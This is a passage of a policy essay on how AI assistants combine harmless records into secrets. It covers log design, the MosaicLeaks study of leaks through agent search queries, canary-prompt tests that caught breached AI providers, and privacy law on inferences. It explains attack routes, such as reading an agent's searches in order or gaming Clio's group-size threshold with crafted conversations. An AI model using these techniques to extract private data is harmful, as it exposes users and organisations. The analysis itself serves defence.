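The Chinese Wall and the privacy budget largely avoid this because neither depends on what the requested data contain. The wall is based on which files the user has opened, and the budget on how much of it the question would use up. A clerk who has used up an allowance of two kinds of record gets the same refusal whether or not the ship is sailing. However, the assistant also refuses in all the weeks when the third record would be harmless.

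Giving a false answer instead of refusing is also risky. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes an office whose cover story gave its speciality as simply "Language", while the database listed its real telephone number. A user could match the number to likely employees, look up their specialities and infer what the office really did. According to the article, the cover story itself supplied the information that completed the inference.

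Restricting the tug booking itself would avoid most of these problems. The assistant wouldn't have to remember who had asked about fuel and leave, and its refusal would be the same every week. Restricting one item works less well for the telephone directory, because no single listing is crucial and the agency's staff need to call one another.

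## What should be logged when the log is itself revealing?

To stop the supply clerk on Friday, the navy's assistant needs a log of what it told the clerk on Monday and Wednesday. If an official decides a week later that the summary's sailing date is Secret, the navy also needs the log to find everyone who read the summary. If the date turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find which source record caused the error. And an official who wants to hide the next departure by classifying one source record needs to know that the exact day came from the tug booking.

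A full log entry for the summary would contain the staff officer's request, the agent's searches, the three records it used out of 400, the model's written reasoning and the answer. A thief who stole the entry would have the sailing date and the evidence for it, without having to find the three relevant records among the 400 and work out what they mean. The log is therefore a compilation, and often more revealing than the records it refers to.

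### What a list of searches gives away

Searches alone can reveal a lot, so leaving the answers out of the log would help less than it seems. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from the web searches of an AI agent that also reads a company's private files. The outsider, who might run the search service or a browser extension that passes searches on, sees the agent's searches in order but not the files, reasoning or final answer.

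The test has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which the agent needs each answer to ask the next. In 790 of them, some answers are in the private files and others are on the web. The files are artificial and cover three companies, and the "web" is a fixed collection of pages.

In one example, the files of a retailer called Lee's Market show that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. The agent first makes two web searches about the company's traffic growth that year. The next question depends on that answer, so the agent then searches for something else that involves 15%. None of the searches gives the growth rate, but an outsider who reads them in order can guess that it was 15%.

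Gurung and colleagues measured three kinds of leak:

- **Intent leakage:** the outsider works out what the agent is researching, such as the traffic growth of Lee's Market.
- **Answer leakage:** the outsider is asked how much the traffic grew and correctly answers 15%.
- **Full-information leakage:** the outsider states that the traffic grew by 15% without being given a question.

Answer leakage slightly overstates the danger, because the outsider sees the question and so knows where to look. The same language model played the outsider and judged the guesses. The main score counts a task as leaking if any answer or claim matches a private fact, even partly. It leaves out intent leakage, which the team considered the least serious kind, though it could be the most serious for an intelligence agency.

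The team ran most of its experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Before any extra training, the model answered every question in the chain correctly in 48.7% of tasks and leaked private information in 34.0%. Telling it not to reveal private information in its searches lowered the leak rate to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less. Among the six models tested, the same instruction greatly reduced leaks in one and had almost no effect in another.

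Training the model only to succeed at the tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised its leak rate from 34.0% to 51.8%. The average number of web searches per task rose from 3.8 to 7.4, which gave the outsider more information. A company that measured only whether the answers were right would have considered this training a success.

### Training an agent to search discreetly

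The team then added a penalty for leaks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model earned rewards for searching in the right place, finding the right document and choosing to read it. If it had already found the document, it earned the full search reward for not searching again.

Having a large model judge every search during training would have cost too much. The team instead trained a small model on 26,734 examples that a larger one had judged. Given a list of searches, the small model estimates the probability *P* that they leak something private. Let *w* be the searches the agent sends in one step, and let *W* be those searches together with its other recent ones. The two costs are:

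Direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

Mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the third Lee's Market search has a leak probability of 0.1 by itself, the first two together have 0.3, and all three have 0.9. The third search's direct cost is zero, but its mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent is penalized for what the search reveals in combination with the first two. If the first two had already reached 0.9, the third would not raise the leak probability and would carry no penalty.

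With this penalty, the leak rate fell to 6.5%, while the success rate was 58.1%, almost as high as with training for success alone. The model had learned to word its searches differently. It made 5.1 web searches per task, more than before training, but the share naming the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage from 17.3% to 5.3%. Adding a filter that removed every name from the searches reduced the leak rate to 1.1%, but also reduced the success rate to 52.6%.

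The penalty considers only searches made for the current question and the one before it, so it could miss a leak spread over a longer chain. The final test gave the outsider all the searches for a task, but not searches from several tasks or employees, which a search company would see. The extra searches could make the outsider's job harder, because unrelated ones would be mixed in, or easier, because one employee's searches may explain another's.

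The leak rate also depends on which model is reading. When a different model, Opus 4.7, played the outsider and judge on 100 tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's tasks, while the usual outsider and judge model found them in 7.3%. The order of the three versions stayed the same. Stored logs, like released documents, may therefore reveal more to later models.

The test has other limits. The questions are artificial, since few people would ask what else reached 15%. Nobody checked by hand that every "private" fact was sensitive. The team applied the training only to models with up to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The basic finding probably still applies to the naval unit. An assistant that searched the public web for the unit's usual route, and then for the tide at its home port on 12 March, would give the search company a good idea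 of when the unit was leaving. The company would also decide how long to keep its log of those searches.

### What analysts' searches would show

In November 2026, intruders breached a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to draw intelligence from public, unclassified material (Xinhua, *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack*, 2026, relaying a report by The New York Times). Such material can include data from commercial vendors, which may be highly revealing when combined with other data.

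In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) cited a source who said the hack caused a disruption but only limited exposure, and did not involve classified networks or information. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* that one person confirmed the breach and another said the disruption was over. The CIA declined to comment. Starks did not report who was responsible or whether the intruders had seen any of the analysts' searches.

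Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such a system would be worth attacking even though the news articles and satellite images in it are not secret. Analysts' searches and the topics they track would show an adversary American intelligence priorities and blind spots. Bernstein was describing what an intruder could learn, and his comment is not evidence that these intruders learned it.

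A search log can reveal analysts' priorities. If analysts looked up one port ten times a month for a year and then 200 times in a week, a reader of the log would know that something had changed without opening a document. Blind spots are harder to infer. A lack of searches about a port could mean that nobody is watching it, or that the analysts watching it work on a classified network.

### Copies in other people's logs

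An organisation that deletes its own log may leave copies elsewhere, because an AI request can pass through several companies. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests on to inference providers, which run the models. Some providers offer zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that under this policy they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request.

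*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos checked what happens to prompts sent to AI services. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services. Each contained unique web links and working login credentials, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Dragos could trace each link or credential, known as a canary, to a specific prompt. If one was used, Dragos knew that a person or program had read that prompt.

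The team found attackers stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the stolen keys within hours. Real customers' requests went through the same providers, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention setting. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that the attackers also got keys from requests that the provider in the largest breach had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, deleting the requests afterwards would not have prevented the theft.

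Other copies were made without a break-in. Some sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected customers' prompts. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

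OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and removed the zero-retention status of 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model. The tests did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese company whose models OpenRouter offered, said its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests into a security log and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero retention, so the log held data that customers had asked the company not to keep. MiniMax switched the monitoring off on the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses. It found no sign that anyone else had received the prompts or answers themselves.

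The test could detect only readers who used the bait. Someone who read a prompt for its contents, such as a sailing date, would have no reason to try the login key. Dragos's findings therefore can't show that the other providers were safe. The navy could still plant canaries in its own logs, such as a link to a document called "revised sailing orders" that no real user would open. A curious intruder might click the link and set off the alarm, but one who already had the date from the log would have less reason to.

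### When a court or the law requires the log

A court can override a company's plans to delete its logs. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep all its ChatGPT logs in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, which wanted to look for evidence of infringement, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* recounts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*, the order included deleted chats and data from other companies' software that used OpenAI's models. OpenAI called the order an overreach, but another judge upheld it in June, as Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*.

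The two sides later agreed that OpenAI would no longer have to keep new logs from 26 September 2025, with some exceptions. The order recording this agreement, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still be stored. OpenAI (2025) said that only a small, audited legal and security team could see the stored logs.

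The newspapers also wanted to read logs, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million anonymised ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Law360 reported that she thought OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs failed to protect users. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported in December that the company had failed to keep the logs out of the case.

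Court orders can limit who reads the logs and what they do with them. De-identification is a weaker protection, as researchers showed when they identified scientists from Anthropic's edited interviews. It would do even less for the naval unit, because removing the staff officer's name from a log entry would still leave the sailing date.

American agencies also have less freedom than companies to delete their logs. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency can destroy its records only on a schedule the National Archives has approved. An AI conversation can be a record if it documents the agency's work. General schedules let agencies delete short-lived working material once they no longer need it, but they would probably have to keep a summary longer if it led an officer to change a plan. GenAI.mil already saves users' conversations, so the navy has to decide which are short-lived working material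 and which it must keep longer.

Anyone can also request such records under the Freedom of Information Act. Suppose a reporter asks for the assistant's log for early March. Each of the clerk's three answers is unclassified, so the navy would have to argue that the log as a whole is a classified compilation. That argument would be easier to make if an official had decided the log was classified before the request arrived.

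### Keeping summaries instead of conversations

When an organisation logs transcripts, its own staff can read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats contained sensitive personal information. An organisation that only wants to know how people use its assistant can avoid much of this exposure by giving its analysts summaries instead.

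Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system removes groups that are too small, and a model checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn, without opening any conversations, that many people ask for help with spreadsheets.

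Clio shows broad patterns of use, so it suits an organisation that wants to spot a new kind of misuse. The navy cannot use it to trace where the assistant got the date of 12 March. Clio also needs the original conversations, and a thief who gets access to those does not need the summaries.

The minimum group size protects individuals better than it protects groups. If 60 sailors asked the assistant about finding pet sitters from 12 March, their questions would easily meet the minimum. The description could leave out every name and still reveal when the ship was leaving.

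An attacker might also get around the minimum group size. If they knew a few facts about one user, they could start many conversations containing those facts, so that the system grouped them with the target's conversation. Anything in the group's description that the attacker had not written might then have come from the target. Counting users rather than conversations makes this harder but does not stop an attacker with many accounts.

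In 2025, researchers at Google described Urania, a similar system that uses differential privacy when it forms the groups and chooses keywords to describe them. In their own privacy test, Urania did better than a simplified version of Clio. Its guarantee limits what an attacker could learn about one target's conversation, but it would not hide the sailors' shared departure date.

### Choosing what to keep

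The designs differ mainly in what an investigator can still find out and what a thief would get.

| Design | What an investigator can find out | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | How the model reached a conclusion, who saw it, and what each person has asked | The same |
| Source identifiers with hashes | Which records the model used, and whether anyone has changed them since | A list of the records that matter |
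| Split custody | Whatever the log contains, if all the key holders agree | Nothing readable, unless they also get every part of the key |
| Short retention | Recent events only | Recent entries, plus new ones for as long as they stay |
| Log labelled at the level of the output | Whatever the log contains, if the investigator has the clearance | Nothing, unless they can reach the more secure system |
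| Summaries of use | General patterns | General patterns, including those of a whole crew |

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. The log for the naval summary could list three record numbers and three hashes, with no text. If an official later wanted to know where the date came from, somebody could open those records and use the hashes to check that they were the versions the model had read.

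An ordinary hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. A thief who knows the harbour's booking form and needs only the day and half-hour slot of a booking in March has 31 × 48, or 1,488, possibilities to check. A laptop could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. The navy could prevent this with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key stored elsewhere. Record numbers need care too, since "TUG-0312" reveals almost as much as the booking.

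The navy could split custody of the log by encrypting it and dividing the key between the unit and a security office, so that neither could read the log alone. Dividing the entries would work less well. If the harbour office kept only the harbour searches, a thief there would still see that somebody had looked up this unit's tug. But a split key would make the log useless for stopping the clerk on Friday, because the assistant would need two people's permission to check what the clerk had asked on Monday.

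Short retention helps most against a thief who breaks in once and leaves. If the navy keeps its logs for *R* days and an intruder stays for *T* days, the intruder can read about *R* + *T* days of entries. For an intruder who stays for 120 days, cutting retention from two years to 30 days reduces that total from 850 days to 150, but cutting it further to one day only reduces it to 121. The navy also needs to keep entries long enough to investigate a leak, and Dragos saw one of its links opened 24 days after sending it.

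The risk from a single entry fades once the ship has left, but two years of entries could show how many days usually pass between cancelled leave and departure. That would help an adversary predict the next departure.

Giving each log entry the same classification as the output it records is a sensible minimum. If a reviewer marks a summary Secret, the log entry containing it should be Secret too, and the software should move that entry to a system approved for Secret material. The model's reasoning needs its own check, because it may contain a conclusion that the answer leaves out. But labelling entries individually doesn't protect information that they reveal only in combination. The clerk's three answers would produce three unclassified entries, and anyone who read them together would learn the date.

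An official has to judge the log as a whole. If the assistant can reach records that combine into a secret, the safest choice is to treat the log as Secret from the start. The people who maintain it would then need clearances, which is expensive for a system that otherwise handles only leave notices and fuel orders.

The navy could reduce the risk by keeping less. To enforce a limit on combinations, the assistant needs only a table like the Chinese Wall's. For a crew of 200 and three kinds of record, that is 600 yes-or-no entries, and an adversary who stole it would learn very little. A separate encrypted log could hold the record numbers, the keyed hashes and the names of the people who received each answer. The navy could then delete most transcripts after a few weeks, if its records schedule allowed it, and keep only those a reviewer had flagged.

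This arrangement would fail if nobody had expected the dangerous combination. If the clerk worked out the date from food orders and a harbour pilot's roster, the table would show nothing unusual. The encrypted log would list the records but not the wording of the answers. Only a transcript would show exactly what the assistant had told the clerk, and the navy might have deleted it before anyone wanted to read it. A unit with a new assistant therefore has a good reason to keep full transcripts on a Secret system for the first few months, until it knows which combinations to watch for.

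## Does privacy law cover what an AI infers about a person?

A person whose illness turns up in an employer's AI summary has to rely on privacy law. In the European Union, a conclusion about an identifiable person is itself personal data, even if it comes entirely from public sources. American law mostly restricts how governments and companies obtain information and has few rules about what they infer from it, though California is a partial exception.

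In a hypothetical case, a manager in Dublin asks an AI assistant why a project is late. The assistant opens the project plan, along with the calendar and taxi receipts of an employee called Mark. Mark has told nobody that he is ill, but he has blocked out every third Thursday in his calendar, and the receipts show trips to a street with a cancer clinic. The assistant answers that the delays fall on the days when Mark has cancer treatment.

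### A profile can intrude more than its parts

In 1998 a Barcelona newspaper printed two short notices, ordered by the labour ministry, about the auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. More than a decade later, the notices still came up when anyone searched for his name on Google, although he had settled the matter years earlier. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices online but ordered Google to remove the links to them.

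The EU's Court of Justice supported that approach in *Google Spain* (2014). It reasoned that searching for a name produces "a structured overview" of a person's life by bringing together facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The list of results can therefore intrude on privacy more than a page it links to, and Google may have to remove a link even if the page is accurate and lawful. The public's interest in the information can still outweigh the person's privacy, especially if the person has a role in public life.

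The Court protected the collection but left the pieces public, an approach Arvin Quist had advised officials against. It makes more sense for privacy than for military secrets, because a foreign navy will keep looking for the pieces, while most people who look up a job applicant will stop at the first page of results. Unlike a list of links, an AI dossier also states conclusions that none of the linked pages contains.

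### When ordinary data reveal a sensitive trait

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include data about health and sexual orientation, and data revealing political opinions or religious beliefs. Organisations may use such data only with a specific justification, such as that the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the data public.

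In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered whether this protection covers traits that a reader has to deduce. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the ethics commission published much of this online. One director refused to file a declaration. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as using sensitive data, even if the reader needs "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" to work out the orientation.

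Later rulings applied the ban to conclusions that are uncertain or wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the ban applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

Mark's employer would therefore need one of the justifications in the GDPR for the assistant's sentence, even if the sentence was a guess or an accident. Employment law may let a company use health data to adjust someone's hours, but that hardly covers telling a manager why a project is late. The same would apply if a summary of a colleague's travel and emergency contacts implied that she was gay.

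The Court's approach could become too broad, because the more a model can deduce, the more data become sensitive. A taxi receipt could be health data if an assistant can match it with a calendar and a map. Under the Meta ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This is close to a high-water mark rule for personal data. An employer that applied it strictly would find it hard to keep a calendar, because one medical appointment could make every entry sensitive. The Court has not settled how long a chain of deduction can be before the starting data stop counting as sensitive.

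### Seeing the conclusion and correcting it

The GDPR gives Mark the right to a copy of his personal data, and two Court of Justice rulings help show whether that includes an opinion about him. In 2014, the court held that applicants for Dutch residence permits could see the facts about themselves in an official's file, but not the legal analysis based on those facts. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on the exam paper of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, were Nowak's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The sentence about Mark's treatment resembles the examiner's comments more than the legal analysis, so he should be able to get it, along with any copy in the assistant's log or stored reasoning.

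He first has to suspect that it exists. Employers must tell staff in general terms how they use personal data, but few would tell an employee about one sentence in an answer to someone else.

Mark can also demand that inaccurate data be corrected. Suppose he was taking his father to the clinic. To show that the assistant was wrong, he would probably have to reveal his father's illness. Deleting the sentence may not help for long, because the assistant could write it again from the same calendar and receipts. A lasting correction would have to stop the assistant from opening those records together or from drawing conclusions about health.

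If the conclusion is true, Mark has nothing to correct, so he would have to argue that the company had no right to use the information and must erase it. A sailor in a European navy might not have even these rights, because the GDPR doesn't apply to national security activities.

### The digital omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, an early draft would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait, excluding information that only allows the trait to be inferred. A statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have had extra protection, but a visit to a clinic's website would not, and neither would Mark's receipts. The Commission left this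 change out of the proposal it published.

The published version still contained two changes that matter for inferences. The first would change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. The second would let organisations refuse, or charge for, access requests that people make for reasons other than protecting their data. Mark might then have trouble getting the assistant's answer if he wanted it as evidence against his employer. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected to restricting the right of access, which it called the central right of the people whose data are at stake.

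The governments of the member states opposed the new definition. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that removed both the new definition and proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had reached a common position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition, adds standards for data stripped of direct identifiers, and allows some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards.

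The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and final negotiations can't begin until it does. In early December, the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the largest political group had halted the Parliament's talks. The law firm NautaDutilh says in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Council wanted to adopt the package by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. Until a final text takes effect, the current rules apply in full.

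The dispute over the definition may matter less as AI improves. Under the current GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, considering the cost and time required. An agent like Lermen and colleagues' can now name many anonymous users for a few dollars each. Under either definition, a company that holds anonymous accounts like these would find it hard to argue that identifying their owners is impractical.

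### Practical obscurity in American law

The American case closest to *Google Spain* is *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers whose company was suspected of getting defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three brothers after they died, but not those of the fourth, Charles Medico. Most entries in such a record are public somewhere, because courts and police stations keep their own files on arrests and convictions.

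The Supreme Court ruled for the FBI. It saw a great difference between files scattered around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information", and said Medico had an interest in the "practical obscurity" of his past.

That interest only gave an agency a reason to refuse a request. The ruling did not stop a reporter from visiting every courthouse, and it would not stop an AI agent from searching every court website today. If an AI agent could rebuild Medico's record in an afternoon, the journalists might argue that he had no obscurity left to protect. The FBI could answer that releasing an official summary would still hurt him. The Court partly supported that answer when it linked privacy to a person's control over information about themselves, an interest that remains even when searching is easy.

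### From 28 days of tracking to two hours

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search. Following somebody on a public road is not normally a search. In 2010, a federal appeals court decided that tracking a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, for a month was a search. The police had tracked his car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a stranger might see one trip, but nobody would see them all, and together they would reveal far more about his life. It took this reasoning from the government's mosaic theory and cited *CIA v. Sims*, in which the argument had helped the CIA.

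The Supreme Court also ruled for Jones in 2012, but mainly because the police had attached the device to the car. In separate opinions, five justices accepted that long-term tracking can itself invade privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that idea to seven days of phone-company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The government argued that the records were imprecise and that investigators had to infer where he had been. The Court answered that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search".

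In June 2026 the time limit largely disappeared. The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a bank robbery in Virginia. Police had a warrant requiring Google to provide location data for every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them records for 19 users, with names withheld. Police narrowed the list to nine users and got two hours of movements for each, then narrowed it to three and got their names. One of the three was Okello Chatrie.

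The government argued that two hours were too short to reveal much about anyone. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also rejected any threshold, asking whether, if six hours were exempt, an officer could request one morning and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon. The Army's five-record rule had the same weakness. Kagan concluded that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much the police obtain. The Court left the warrant's validity for a lower court to decide.

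Defendants like Chatrie therefore no longer need a mosaic argument. Jones's lawyers had to show that 28 days of trips revealed something that one trip did not, but when police demand a person's phone records, even the first record is protected. The argument could still matter for information that isn't protected individually, such as roadside camera sightings of a car. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning, asking why two hours of digital tracking invade a person's privacy when an officer could follow that person for as long without a warrant.

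These rulings restrict how the government gets data. Once the police lawfully obtain records, the Fourth Amendment puts few limits on what a detective or a model may infer from them.

### California's rule on inferences

California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them "to create a profile" of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes and similar traits. In a March 2022 opinion, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that when a person asks a business for their data, the business must also hand over the inferences it made internally, wherever the underlying information came from.

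The law covers inferences drawn from public records, even though it largely excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. A business need not give a customer a copy of the local tax roll, but if it uses the tax roll to infer that the customer is likely to move house, it must disclose the inference.

An inference counts only if the business uses it to build a profile. Bonta's example of one that doesn't count was a full postal code that a shop works out to deliver a parcel. If Mark worked for a large company in California and an answer about a late project mentioned his treatment in passing, that remark might not count either. It probably would if the company saved it in a file on his reliability. The right to deletion is also narrower, because it covers only information the business collected from the person. Mark could ask to see the inference and have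 it corrected if it was wrong, but the company might be able to keep it.

Courts don't have to follow Bonta's opinion, although they usually give such opinions weight. The legislature has since made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. None of this binds the federal government, because the law applies only to businesses.

### Records the government buys

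Federal agencies also buy user records that phone apps and websites have sold to brokers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an analysis by a critic at the Brennan Center, reports that agencies read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant only when the government forces a company to hand over records, not when it buys them. The article recounts press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

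These purchases became part of a public dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War. In January, the department asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either condition.

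Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal the next month in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that, to the extent such surveillance was legal, the law had not caught up with AI.

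The department wanted permission for "any lawful use". According to Just Security, its chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, called the designation legally unsound and said the company would challenge it in court, which it then did. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI. One of them, OpenAI, said its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance.

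The department says mass surveillance is illegal, and Amodei says buying and combining the records is legal. Both can be right if buying and combining them doesn't count as surveillance. Just Security attributes that view to the Pentagon, but also describes it as an assumption that the official reassurances leave unstated. If surveillance means forcing a company to produce records, an agency could use a model to profile every American from purchased data without breaking a promise not to conduct surveillance.

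Some arguments support the narrow definition. The Fourth Amendment has long allowed private parties to give the government information voluntarily, and anyone with enough money can buy the same records. Government purchases of these records can also yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, as The Spokesman-Review reported. The department can also reasonably object to a supplier setting limits that Congress has not.

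But buying records can produce the same profile as ordering a company to hand them over, and the person in them notices no difference. *Chatrie* supports treating the two alike, since Kagan wrote that people don't truly share their location with a company just by using their phones. If so, the company's willingness to sell the data shouldn't settle whether the government needs a warrant. The decision doesn't address purchases, though. After the ruling, Don Bell of The Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to ban buying such data without a warrant.

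The cost of having analysts sort and match purchased records used to limit what an agency could do with them. Chen and colleagues put the price of their profiling agent at about $3 a person, and at that rate, covering some 340 million Americans would cost roughly $1 billion. Purchased location records differ from the web pages that agent used, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, but a defence department could now afford it.

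Existing rules leave most decisions to the agencies. A 2024 framework for intelligence agencies requires extra protection for commercial data that contain a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying details, or that reveal a "pattern of life" for more than a minimal number of them. Each agency decides what those terms mean. An official may judge a dataset harmless when the agency buys it, and a model may reveal a pattern of life only later, by combining it with another dataset. A June 2026 presidential memorandum requires AI use to respect privacy law but gives no details. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict agencies' data purchases, but the Senate did not take it up, and similar bills are pending.

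### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating inferences directly. They thought European law focused too much on input data and too little on the inferences drawn from it, and cited the residence-permit and examination cases as evidence. Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify, particularly when an organisation uses them for important decisions.

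Before relying on such an inference, the organisation would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. In Mark's case, the employer would probably fail at the first step, because taxi receipts are not an acceptable basis for judging an employee's health. The employer would fail even if the assistant was right about Mark's health, which is the main advantage over a right to correction. The third step would be difficult to satisfy when the inference comes from a language model, because nobody has measured how accurately these models infer health conditions from receipts.

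One objection is that drawing a conclusion about somebody and telling others is speech. In 2000, the American law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument against information privacy rules in general. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing what doctors prescribed. An American version of the right would therefore be more likely to survive in court if it applied to decisions, such as refusing someone a job, than if it banned drawing the conclusion. That would protect Mark from being dismissed, but it would not keep his illness private. European law gives privacy more weight and makes exceptions for journalism.

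Companies also object that explaining an inference would expose their trade secrets. Under Bonta's opinion, a business may be able to protect its algorithm but must normally disclose what it concluded. In 2025, the Court of Justice took a similar approach in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. She was entitled to a real explanation of how the company had used her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

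An inference is harder to define. California's law includes any conclusion derived from facts or "another source of information", which could describe almost every sentence in an AI summary. Limiting the right to conclusions that no single input states would exclude copying, but an assistant that copies the word "oncology" from Mark's calendar reveals as much as one that infers it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal partly avoids the problem because it depends on how an organisation uses a conclusion. That works for a credit score, which a lender calculates for a known purpose. But the assistant produced the sentence about Mark for no purpose, and the manager has already read it by the time anyone asks whether it was reasonable.

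## Who controls a dangerous conclusion drawn from public information?

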